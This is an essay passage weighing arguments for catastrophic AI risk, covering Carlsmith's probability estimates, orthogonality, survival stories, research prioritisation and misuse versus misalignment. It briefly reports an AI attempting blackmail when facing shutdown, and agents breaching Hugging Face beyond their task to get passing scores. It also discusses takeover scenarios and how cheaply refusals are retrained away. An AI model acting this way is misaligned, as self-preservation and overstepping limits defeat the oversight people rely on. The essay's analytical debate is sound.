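Defenders of the view that a powerful AI system would seek more power have some support from the recent behaviour of AI models, as well as from theorems and thought experiments. Claude attempted blackmail when it faced shutdown in an experiment, and OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' attack resembled the kind of act Thorstad says he wouldn't commit, which is robbing a bank even if he could get away with it.

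Both cases support a modest version of Goal Pursuit, since some AI agents do resist shutdown or take unauthorised access when it helps with what they are doing. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents recognised that they were overstepping their task but carried on, which is the gap between knowing and doing that Turner described. This weakens Thorstad's appeal to the moral understanding of language models.

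Neither case comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The blackmail experiment used an invented situation, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get passing scores, which did not require controlling humanity. The behaviour was not universal in either case.

The agents didn't seek more, but they had no realistic way to gain lasting power over people. On Carlsmith's account, even an agent that wanted such power would have had little reason to try for it. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what the same dispositions would lead to in a system that could take over easily.

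Thorstad argues that the arguments for convergence aren't strong enough to justify the level of concern among policymakers. Tarsney thinks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. These views are compatible, because Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is that high. His proofs assume nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

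## Whether the argument for catastrophe is valid and how probable its conclusion is

The claim that a powerful AI system would probably seek more power is only one premise in an argument for catastrophe. Even if that premise is true, the conclusion might not follow from the premises, or it might follow but be improbable because it depends on so many premises all being true.

### Two kinds of intelligence

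Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's 2012 paper).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

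On this view, both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow. The same mistake occurs in this argument: light suitcases are easy to carry, this suitcase is light (in colour), so it is easy to carry.

They take intelligence in the premise about control to be general, meaning the kind people have but much more of it. They take intelligence in the orthogonality thesis to be instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal without considering whether the goal is good.

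If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI much better at thinking than people couldn't do the same.

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to take into account that it needs electricity or that someone might switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to reason about such things would also be able to examine its goal. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the standard argument,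 it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go, a limit they find arbitrary.

They add that they may be wrong, and that so much is at stake that the risk is worth investigating anyway.

### Replies and a repair

One reply is that the Go program could have all these thoughts and still carry on as before, because the orthogonality thesis is about what a system wants, not what it can think about. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) mentions suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. A more intelligent system would get better at losing, but wouldn't come to see that it ought to win. Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply, that an AI might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They answer that philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible,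 so a defender would have to argue for it. They add that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

Another reply is that reflection doesn't always improve people's goals. Intelligent people have thought hard about what to live for and reached very different conclusions, some of them monstrous. An AI that revised its goals might come to care about people less.

In an online discussion that Müller and Cannon had invited, a reader objected to the word "would" in the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. The reader said that few people believe it definitely would, and that most defenders claim only that it could, or that the chance is unacceptably high. One of the authors agreed that they had meant "definitely", and that without it the argument might have a different structure.

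The weaker premise is easier to believe, and it is enough for a conclusion about risk. But "intelligence" can still change meaning during the argument, and the weaker premise makes another mistake possible. A tossed coin could land heads and could land tails, but it can't do both. Similarly, even if an AI could escape control and an AI could have terrible goals, it doesn't follow that the same AI could do both. Müller and Cannon doubt this combination because they suspect that an AI able to escape control would also be able to question its goals.

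A repaired argument therefore has to be about a single system, and it can avoid the word "intelligence" altogether:

1. There is a real chance that people will build an AI system able to disempower humanity.
2. If they do, there is a real chance that it will choose to, however much it has thought about its goals.
3. So there is a real chance that an AI system will disempower humanity.

This argument is valid, as long as a "real chance" can be fairly small. If each premise describes a 10% chance, the conclusion has a probability of 1%. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore defeats the short argument but not every argument for the same conclusion.

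The repair makes the premise about goals harder to defend. As Carlsmith notes, Bostrom's thesis is only that high intelligence and bad goals can go together in principle, and they might rarely do so in practice. A defender has to show that the ways people train AI systems are likely enough to produce such goals.

### The same mistake in the argument from power

The argument from power doesn't use the orthogonality thesis, but it can go wrong in the same way if "power" or "values" changes meaning. Take a program that calculates housing benefit for a million households, using a formula set by law:

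1. The program has power over a million households.
2. The values of whatever has power over people greatly affect how they fare.
3. So the program's values greatly affect a million households.

The first line is true if "power" means any ability to change people's lives, but false if it means the power of a king who can do as he likes. The second line is plausible in the king's sense and false in the broader one. The conclusion is false because the program has to follow the formula. To support the first conclusion of the argument from power, the Power step has to show that AI systems will have real choices whose effects other forces won't cancel. Counting the decisions that pass through AI systems isn't enough to show this.

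The word "values" can change meaning between the Difference step and the final conclusion. In the Difference step, a reliable habit of obeying orders counts as a value. But readers may take the conclusion, that research on AI values deserves priority, to mean teaching machines moral philosophy. The argument supports that only if moral outlook is the disposition that makes the difference, and the disposition that does so might be more mundane, such as whether a system stops when told to.

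### Carlsmith's six premises

A valid argument can still have an improbable conclusion. In a 2021 report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

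Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress may be slower than he expects |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
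| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may serve as warnings |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

Multiplying these probabilities together gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he noted that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Neither figure includes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, or by misaligned systems that don't seek power.

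He calls the numbers unstable. With low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

Carlsmith's total would rise only to just under 10% if someone kept his other numbers but became certain of the early premises, that such systems are possible and that people have strong incentives to build them. Rapid progress in AI capability therefore doesn't settle most of the disagreement, which is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people can contain the ones that do.

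### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Instead of asking how that might happen, they ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories" and raise difficulties for each:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough. But a great deal of money and talent is going into AI, and millions of systems with merely human-level ability might be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons.
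- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But each company and government gains by continuing while the others stop, so it might take a serious accident to bring about a ban.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems don't want to destroy humanity. Indifference would be enough, but even indifferent systems may compete with people for resources or resist human control. Developers would also go on to build more useful systems.
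- **Oversight:** people detect and disable any system that does want to destroy humanity. But this has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, while AI systems keep gaining new abilities.

In this argument, "destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI systems taking political control but leaving people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

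Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They imagine someone who puts most faith in alignment and gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, which makes the probability of destruction 21.6%.

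Cappelen and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assign a 90% probability to every story of how humanity might survive AI, and that moderate estimates put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. To keep the risk below 5%, they must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful.

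A pessimist who gives each survival story a 10% chance thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as an optimist who gives each a 90% chance does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at about 34%, a ratio of only about three.

### A defence of the alignment story

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given a good reason to reject even a 90% chance that alignment works. They expect AI workers to help some people at others' expense, and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that countries also pursue long-term goals, favour their own citizens and fight one another, but those facts alone don't show that countries will destroy humanity. Showing that would require explaining how conflict leads to destruction, for example through nuclear weapons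 and the people in charge of them.

This shows that the argument has a gap, but the comparison with countries is only partly reassuring, because governments need their people and AI systems might not.

Cappelen and colleagues also appeal to instrumental convergence. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that instrumental convergence doesn't establish how much power an agent will pursue. A defender of the claim that AI will destroy humanity would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best option is to seek power even when doing so destroys humanity. Svarc finds this much less plausible, because advanced systems may also want to defer to people or avoid violence.

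Svarc also criticises the evidence Cappelen and colleagues give about current alignment methods. They doubt that training on human ratings of a model's answers, a common alignment method, will prevent destruction. They cite a paper on AI systems that learned the wrong goal, and a list of almost 100 failures collected by the AI company DeepMind. In one of the paper's examples, a model that evaluates sums asks the user an unnecessary question before it answers. The researchers designed many of their examples to show the problem, and they warned that these are little evidence of how common it is. Half of the failures on DeepMind's list are older than the method of training on human ratings.

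Svarc accepts that there may be more worrying examples than an unnecessary question. The attack on Hugging Face is one, though it is also far from an attempt to destroy humanity.

If the person who gives each story a 10% chance raised only the chance of alignment to 90%, the probability of destruction would fall from about 66% to about 7%. Svarc's criticisms show that one set of arguments for a low chance of alignment is weak, but this isn't evidence of safety, so it doesn't establish the 90%.

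### How the framing changes the number

Carlsmith's argument and the four survival stories use the same calculation. In both, a catastrophe requires several things to all happen, and denying one of Carlsmith's premises turns it into a survival story. Yet the two presentations can easily lead the same person to different estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

One reason is the number of steps. Suppose someone gives each of six premises a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If they merged the premises into three pairs and gave each pair 0.8, the result would be about 0.51, but to be consistent they should give each pair 0.64. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower final probability. But a short list can make it easy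 to overlook how many things have to go wrong.

Dependence between the steps can matter even more. Four independent safeguards that each fail with probability 0.5 all fail together with probability of about 0.06. Now suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, governments and companies cooperate, and each safeguard independently fails with probability 0.1. In the other, they race one another, and each independently fails with probability 0.9, so all four fail with probability of about 0.66. Across both futures, each safeguard still fails half the time, but all four fail together with probability (0.1⁴ + 0.9⁴)/2, or about 0.33, which is more than five times the original figure.

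The survival-story calculation can allow for this, because each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. In the example with two futures, the first safeguard fails with probability 0.5. Once it has failed, the world is probably the one with the race, so the second fails with probability 0.82 and each of the others with about 0.9. Using 0.5 for all four would ignore the earlier failures. Carlsmith warns of the same mistake with premises, since people may find it hard to imagine what else would be true if the earlier premises were true.

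The success of one safeguard can make another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster to alarm people, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The estimates also cover very different periods. Carlsmith's ends in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year would add up to about 5% between 2021 and 2070, but to about 86% over two thousand years. Two people could therefore agree on the yearly risk and still report these different totals.

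The framing also affects who seems to bear the burden of proof. When the argument is a list of premises, a sceptic can wait for its defender to establish each one, and doubt about any of them lowers the probability of catastrophe. When it is a list of survival stories, the sceptic has to explain what will save humanity, and the defender can pick holes in each explanation. Cappelen and colleagues count putting the burden of proof on sceptics as an advantage of their approach. But shifting the burden doesn't add any evidence. Stories about survival and destruction can be equally speculative, and a flaw in one is a poor reason to believe the other.

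A better use of the two framings is to estimate the risk both ways and see whether the answers agree. Carlsmith tried this with a three-premise version of his argument, which also gave about 5%, and with versions about avoiding catastrophe, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He thinks this did little to remove possible bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of his original six premises. Someone who hadn't already settled on a number would learn more from it.

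## From important to worth prioritising

Suppose two people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is so easy that AI companies will manage it without help, and a 10% chance that it is so hard that nobody will. The other thinks the outcome depends on how many good researchers start work in the next five years. Although they agree about the risk, only the second has a reason to pay for another researcher.

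The Priority step is the claim that consequential things deserve priority in research. This is false if alignment is either easy or hopeless, because AI systems' values could then matter enormously even though extra research on them would change nothing.

### Garfinkel's objection

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, made a similar objection in 2018. This was a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where time and money do the most good. He described an intuitive "AI is a big deal" argument:

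1. It is more pressing to affect future generations than to affect only the world today.
2. Technology is likely to make the distant future very different from the present.
3. AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause especially large changes.
4. So working on AI is a very good way to influence the future.

Garfinkel found much of this convincing but denied that the conclusion follows. Steam engines and electricity changed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything their early developers could have done to make a lasting and predictable improvement. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today might not have been able to do much to help. He would have needed leverage, which for Garfinkel means finding something that "could go one way or the other" and would then stay that way.

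He also found gaps in three specific reasons to work on AI. AI might cause wars, but few people had studied whether it would, and even a fairly large war might have little effect on later centuries. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but apart from the major religions, few human choices have lasted that long, and people rarely know in advance which ones they would want to last. AI might cause a catastrophic accident, but the published arguments for this relied heavily on abstract concepts and toy examples.

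The argument from power doesn't need the premise about future generations, which makes it easier to find ways to influence the outcome. Someone who wants AI systems to treat people well over the next thirty years doesn't need to predict the next thousand, but they still need a reason to think that research today would affect how those systems treat people.

In the online discussion of the talk, one reader replied that the earlier revolutions carried no serious chance of an accident that killed everyone. Another argued that a triangular wheel wouldn't have caught on, whereas many different kinds of AI might become powerful, so early choices could affect which kind spreads. This second argument is especially relevant to values, because competition may force every company to build a capable model, but it doesn't favour either of two equally capable models that differ in honesty unless customers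 can tell the difference.

Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI. He thought people couldn't be very sure of having a long-term effect by working on any other cause either. He also thought that probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on AI safety and governance with the very long term in mind, so his case for the work depended a good deal on how few people were doing it.

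### How his position developed

Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* is a long interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in July 2020, about a year after it was recorded, according to Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*. It returns to instability, lock-in and alignment, then examines Bostrom's argument and what follows if AI progress is smooth. Smooth progress matters for leverage because it would probably produce small failures before large ones. People could learn from the small ones, and more of the useful work might happen later, whatever anyone does now.

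In a later podcast, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel still doubts that people could have steered the agricultural and industrial revolutions, mainly because of competition. Farming states could take land from hunter-gatherers, and states that put off industrialising became easier to colonise. Even if everyone had agreed not to farm for 5,000 years, the agreement would have failed once people started planting crops. International agreements are easier to make now, but countries would still have to keep to an agreement to give up something useful.

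He thinks the risk of AI systems getting out of control may be different, because it is a safety problem that might or might not be solved, and the results could be permanent. This seems right, partly because of competition. A state that refused to farm gave up an advantage, but a company that keeps its AI under control may give up very little, since it wants that control anyway.

In 2018 Garfinkel warned about "justification drift", where people stay interested in AI while their reasons keep changing. He admitted that he had moved from worrying mainly about accidents to giving more weight to instability. He later singled out safety as the most distinctive risk, which could be more drift or a reasonable response to new arguments.

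Some of his complaints no longer apply. He said that hardly anyone had written detailed criticism of the case for AI risk, and Grace, Thorstad, and Müller and Cannon have since done so. He also doubted that people would make any irreversible decision about AI soon. If machines took a thousand years to gain control, he said, work today would have little effect on how it happened. AI companies already delegate part of their research to their own models, so a much earlier handover is easier to imagine than it was in 2018.

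### What the Priority step leaves out

To get from "AI values will be consequential" to "research on them deserves the next grant", the argument needs four further premises:

1. Extra research would change the outcome for the better.
2. Other people would not do the same research anyway.
3. People could not do it just as well later.
4. The money or effort would not do more good elsewhere.

Flint argues that something would probably help, but this doesn't establish the first premise for any particular project. Some alignment research might even increase the danger.

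The second premise is in tension with the reason for thinking AI safety offers unusual leverage. If companies don't want their AI systems to get out of control, they will pay for some of the research themselves. A bank will pay to stop its AI from giving money away. It has less reason to pay for research that would mostly protect other banks' customers, or to prevent a disaster so large that the bank wouldn't survive to pay compensation. Outside funding is therefore most likely to make a difference where the benefits go to people other than the company. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says that safety will not be solved on its own, a claim its author deliberately leaves unhedged. The claim may be true of some parts of the field but not others.

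There are reasons to start work on AI's values now, even though later researchers will have better tools, more advanced systems to study and perhaps AI assistants. It takes years to train a researcher, and a company may find it hard to replace a training method that its whole business relies on. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* denies that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem. Even if one could, somebody would have to check its work, and people may need to learn how before it arrives.

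### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often use a framework that combines the first and last of these premises. It compares problems by scale (how much good it would do to solve them), neglectedness (how little work they already receive) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). One version puts them into a formula for the good that one more year of work would do:

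Good done = *S* × *T* × *N*

*S* is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. *T* is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing the total work by 1%. *N* is the percentage that one person working for a year adds to the total work. If 100 people already work on a problem, one more person working for a year adds 1%. If 1,000 people already work on it, the same person adds 0.1% and does a tenth as much good, assuming *S* and *T* stay the same. *T* and *N* together measure leverage, as defined at the start.

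Neglect doesn't always make a problem more worth prioritising. A problem may have few researchers because the previous ones made no progress, in which case *T* is low. And a researcher with no colleagues to check her work may achieve less than the tenth person to join her.

Leverage can outweigh scale, as an example with invented numbers shows. Problem A has stakes of 100, and a year of work raises the chance of solving it by 0.0001. Problem B has stakes of 10, and a year of work raises the chance of solving it by 0.01. The expected value of a year's work is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 on A and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 on B. The work is therefore expected to do ten times as much good on B, even though A is ten times as important.

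Although B comes first, later years of work may achieve more on A. If each year on B achieves half as much as the year before, the first four are worth 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The fifth is worth only 0.00625, less than the 0.01 from a year on A, so it should go to A. The ranking also depends heavily on how much a year on A raises the chance of success, which nobody can estimate precisely. If it raised the chance by 0.002 instead of 0.0001, the year would be worth 0.2 and A should come first.

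### Whether a small probability is enough

*The basic argument for AI safety*, which the philosopher Richard Chappell posted in January 2026, is an attempt to reach a practical conclusion without estimating any of this. It is the "ultra-minimal argument" that appears under the subtitle *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*:

1. It is only a matter of time before people develop superintelligence.
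2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and it has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction, and a 1% chance within a decade of building something this dangerous is credible enough.
5. So AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

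Chappell addresses people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and his argument is a fairly strong answer to them. Hospitals use similar reasoning when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary examination. But his conclusion is weaker than the Priority step. It doesn't compare AI risk with other uses of the money, and it leaves open what form the response should take, so the precautions might have nothing to do with AI systems' values.

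In the comments, an AI researcher argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% without strong evidence otherwise, and that rapid progress isn't such evidence. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do, and nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still accepted a 1% chance of rapid progress. He also thought it incredible to deny that the present would rank among the fifty or hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. AI's mathematical results since then have made a figure far below 1% harder to defend.

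The same commenter also objected that AI safety would be a poor choice even at 1%, because it is neither neglected nor tractable. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to respond. Another commenter thought society should spend something on the risk, but personally gave to animal welfare. Those positions are consistent, because society can be right to spend some money on a problem even if an additional donation would do more good elsewhere.

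A third commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, and doubted that more work was urgent. A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose 1,000 researchers work for ten years and reduce the risk by a tenth. If the risk was 1%, it falls to 0.9%. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight million lives on average, or 800 for each year of one researcher's work. If the risk was one in ten million, each year of a researcher's work saves 0.008 lives on average.

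Suppose also that a researcher costs $200,000 a year and that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so the same money would save 40 lives through the charity. Research does twenty times as much good as the charity if the risk is 1%, but the charity does 5,000 times as much good as research if the risk is one in ten million. The charity would also do more good if the researchers reduced a 1% risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, because each year of work would then save eight lives. So a 1% risk is enough to justify investigation, but it doesn't show that research is the best use of the money. Someone who also counts future generations will get much larger figures for research.

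Those larger figures can raise a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing the wallet over. Chappell is inclined to answer that the more extravagant the promise, the less likely it is to be true. But he finds the astronomical stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the stranger's promise.

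The comparison with the mugger doesn't fit a 1% risk. In the calculation, one year of research lowers the risk of extinction by only one in ten million, but that research is a small part of a large effort that has a fair chance of working. One person's vote is similar. The mugger's offer involves no such effort, and nobody has evidence that what he promises could happen. Someone who thinks the whole field has almost no chance of affecting the outcome is closer to the position of the mugger's victim.

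*AI risk timelines* (2026) treats even a 10% chance of AGI as a crisis, and compares it to astronomers giving a 10% chance that an object heading for Earth is an alien spacecraft. A commenter objected that the post misunderstands how the forecasts it cites define AGI. Even if the 10% is right, the comparison is a better argument for learning more about AGI than for any particular plan to deal with it.

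### Whether AI risk is a distraction

Some critics think work on catastrophic AI risk does harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps tech executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
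2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute both premises. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Politicians also continued to act on present problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Attention to one risk can also increase attention to others, which counts against the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may be a good way to reduce present harm but do little to prevent extinction.

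Their evidence shows that interest in present harms held steady or grew while interest in existential risk grew. It doesn't rule out that interest in present harms would have grown faster otherwise. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Even if public attention isn't limited in this way, funding and researchers' time are. A foundation can't give the same money to two projects, and a researcher who joins an alignment team won't spend that year checking whether a benefits program treats disabled people fairly. A narrower version of the Distraction Argument therefore applies to the Priority step, which is about this kind of choice. It shows that someone has to compare the options, but not that the fairness check would do more good.

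Swoboda and colleagues discuss another argument about resources, the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, which people already have good reasons to reduce, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. They reply that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Even so, some projects could serve both purposes. For example, a method that makes a benefits program reliably follow the law might also help keep a much more powerful system within its instructions.

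### How crowded the field is

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so technical work doubled in three years while other work grew fivefold. These figures are probably too low. One reader thought the count left out dozens of organisations, and in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the author suspects that university research has grown faster than the new organisations.

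With 1,100 people rather than Garfinkel's hundred, each new person would increase the total by about an eleventh as much in percentage terms. The two figures use different definitions, so this comparison is rough, but Garfinkel's argument from neglectedness is clearly weaker than it was in 2018. The case for prioritising this work now has to rely more on scale and tractability.

The field is still small next to the industry it studies. If each of the 1,100 cost $300,000 a year, which is an assumption, the total would be $330 million, or about 1.3% of the earlier figure of $25.2 billion for investment in generative AI alone. Most research on AI isn't about making it safe, so AI safety can be neglected even if, as the commenter who disagreed said, almost every university studies AI. Technical safety research also includes ways of monitoring and containing AI systems, so 600 is an overestimate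 for research on their values.

Tractability depends on results, which headcounts don't measure. One encouraging result is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its answers to be more ethical and then learns from the rewritten versions. In the discussion of Garfinkel's talk, a reader had speculated that people might use an AI's own abilities to make it do what they mean, and four years later another reader pointed out that Anthropic was doing this with Constitutional AI. Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution. Researchers developed the approach on much weaker models, which is some evidence against the claim that nobody can do useful work before the most advanced systems exist.

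In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents noted that they were outside their task and carried on, which is evidence that such progress has not gone far enough. Training may have greatly improved how AI systems behave in ordinary conversations but done less for how they behave under pressure, which matters more to the argument from power.

Neither example shows how much another hundred researchers would achieve. Researchers could learn more by running the same hidden tests, including impossible tasks and chances to cheat, on each new generation of models, and comparing companies that used a new alignment method with companies that did not. If the method reduced serious misconduct and the improvement lasted as models became more capable, that would be good evidence that the problem is tractable. If misconduct fell just as much without the method, the companies might have solved the problem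 anyway, and a funder would have less reason to pay for more research of that kind.

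## Whether alignment is the right response to powerful AI

Some critics think that if alignment research succeeded, and companies could give AI systems whatever values they chose, people would still be in great danger, or even in more danger than before. These critics agree that AI will be powerful, but would rather slow it down, restrict it, spread control of it more widely or prepare society for it.

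### Dangerous knowledge in anyone's hands

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes that people have built artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms them at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do both good and harm.
2. AI that greatly speeds up science will therefore find dangerous technologies along with useful ones.
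3. Some of these may be so cheap and destructive that a small group could kill most of humanity.
4. Aligning one AI system doesn't stop somebody from building or altering another that will help such a group.
5. Alignment makes AI products more attractive, which speeds up progress towards dangerous technologies.
6. So people who want to make the world safer should usually work on something other than alignment.

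Nielsen illustrates the first line of argument with quantum mechanics. It led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the knowledge behind the weapons.

The third line is a version of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", though Bostrom's own version doesn't require the technology to be cheap. Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer the common feeling that immense destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions of dollars of damage, even though the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014. This shows that harm can far exceed the cost of causing it, but not that anything cheap could kill most people. Nielsen thinks that something could, but admits that an acquaintance he respects enormously finds it extremely unlikely, and neither of them can prove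 their view.

The fourth line of argument is that the pursuit of knowledge has one clear goal, "understand reality as deeply as possible", but armies, companies and hobbyists will disagree about what an AI should refuse to do. Refusals are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model and made it far more helpful with dangerous biology.

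For the fifth line of argument, Nielsen relies mainly on the history of training on human ratings. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began developing this method in the mid-2010s. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. This history is real evidence that alignment work can speed up AI, but nobody knows by how much, because companies badly wanted polite chatbots and might have found another way to make them a year later.

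Nielsen concludes that alignment is mostly "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for anyway. He would rather people worked on governance, a slowdown or defences against dangerous technology, and he suggests they ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society. He thinks alignment is worth working on, but that people who focus only on it will lose sight of the larger goal. In a postscript he goes much further, saying he believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

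The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one of the things people needed, and that the market would keep supplying it. But companies have less reason to pay for research that mostly protects other people, such as finding out what a model would do if it could take over a country. Nielsen's argument is therefore stronger against research that improves products than against research on how AI systems behave when a lot is at stake.

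Alignment can also include refusing to help with misuse. If only a few companies have the most capable systems, refusals by those systems block most people who might ask for help with a weapon. Nielsen is probably right that this protection won't last once others can build or copy such systems. It might still last long enough to be useful if somebody uses the time to prepare.

### Takeover or misuse

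Nielsen dislikes having his worry summarised as misuse, because he thinks the power is dangerous whether people or machines hold it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse to ask whether reducing one danger increases the other.

They start with an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AI system able to dominate humanity may do so, mainly for reasons of instrumental convergence. They consider that argument credible but not established. An aligned system does what some group of people wants, and those people could use it to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores his orders, so alignment researchers would remove one of his main obstacles by making the AI reliable.

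Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be escaped, because it depends on whose goals the system has. An AI aligned with one company's board gives no weight to anybody else, but one aligned with everyone who has moral claims would leave nobody out.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough that it wouldn't take over, but not reliable enough to help a tyrant for years. Another might obey one catastrophic order and be impossible to control afterwards.

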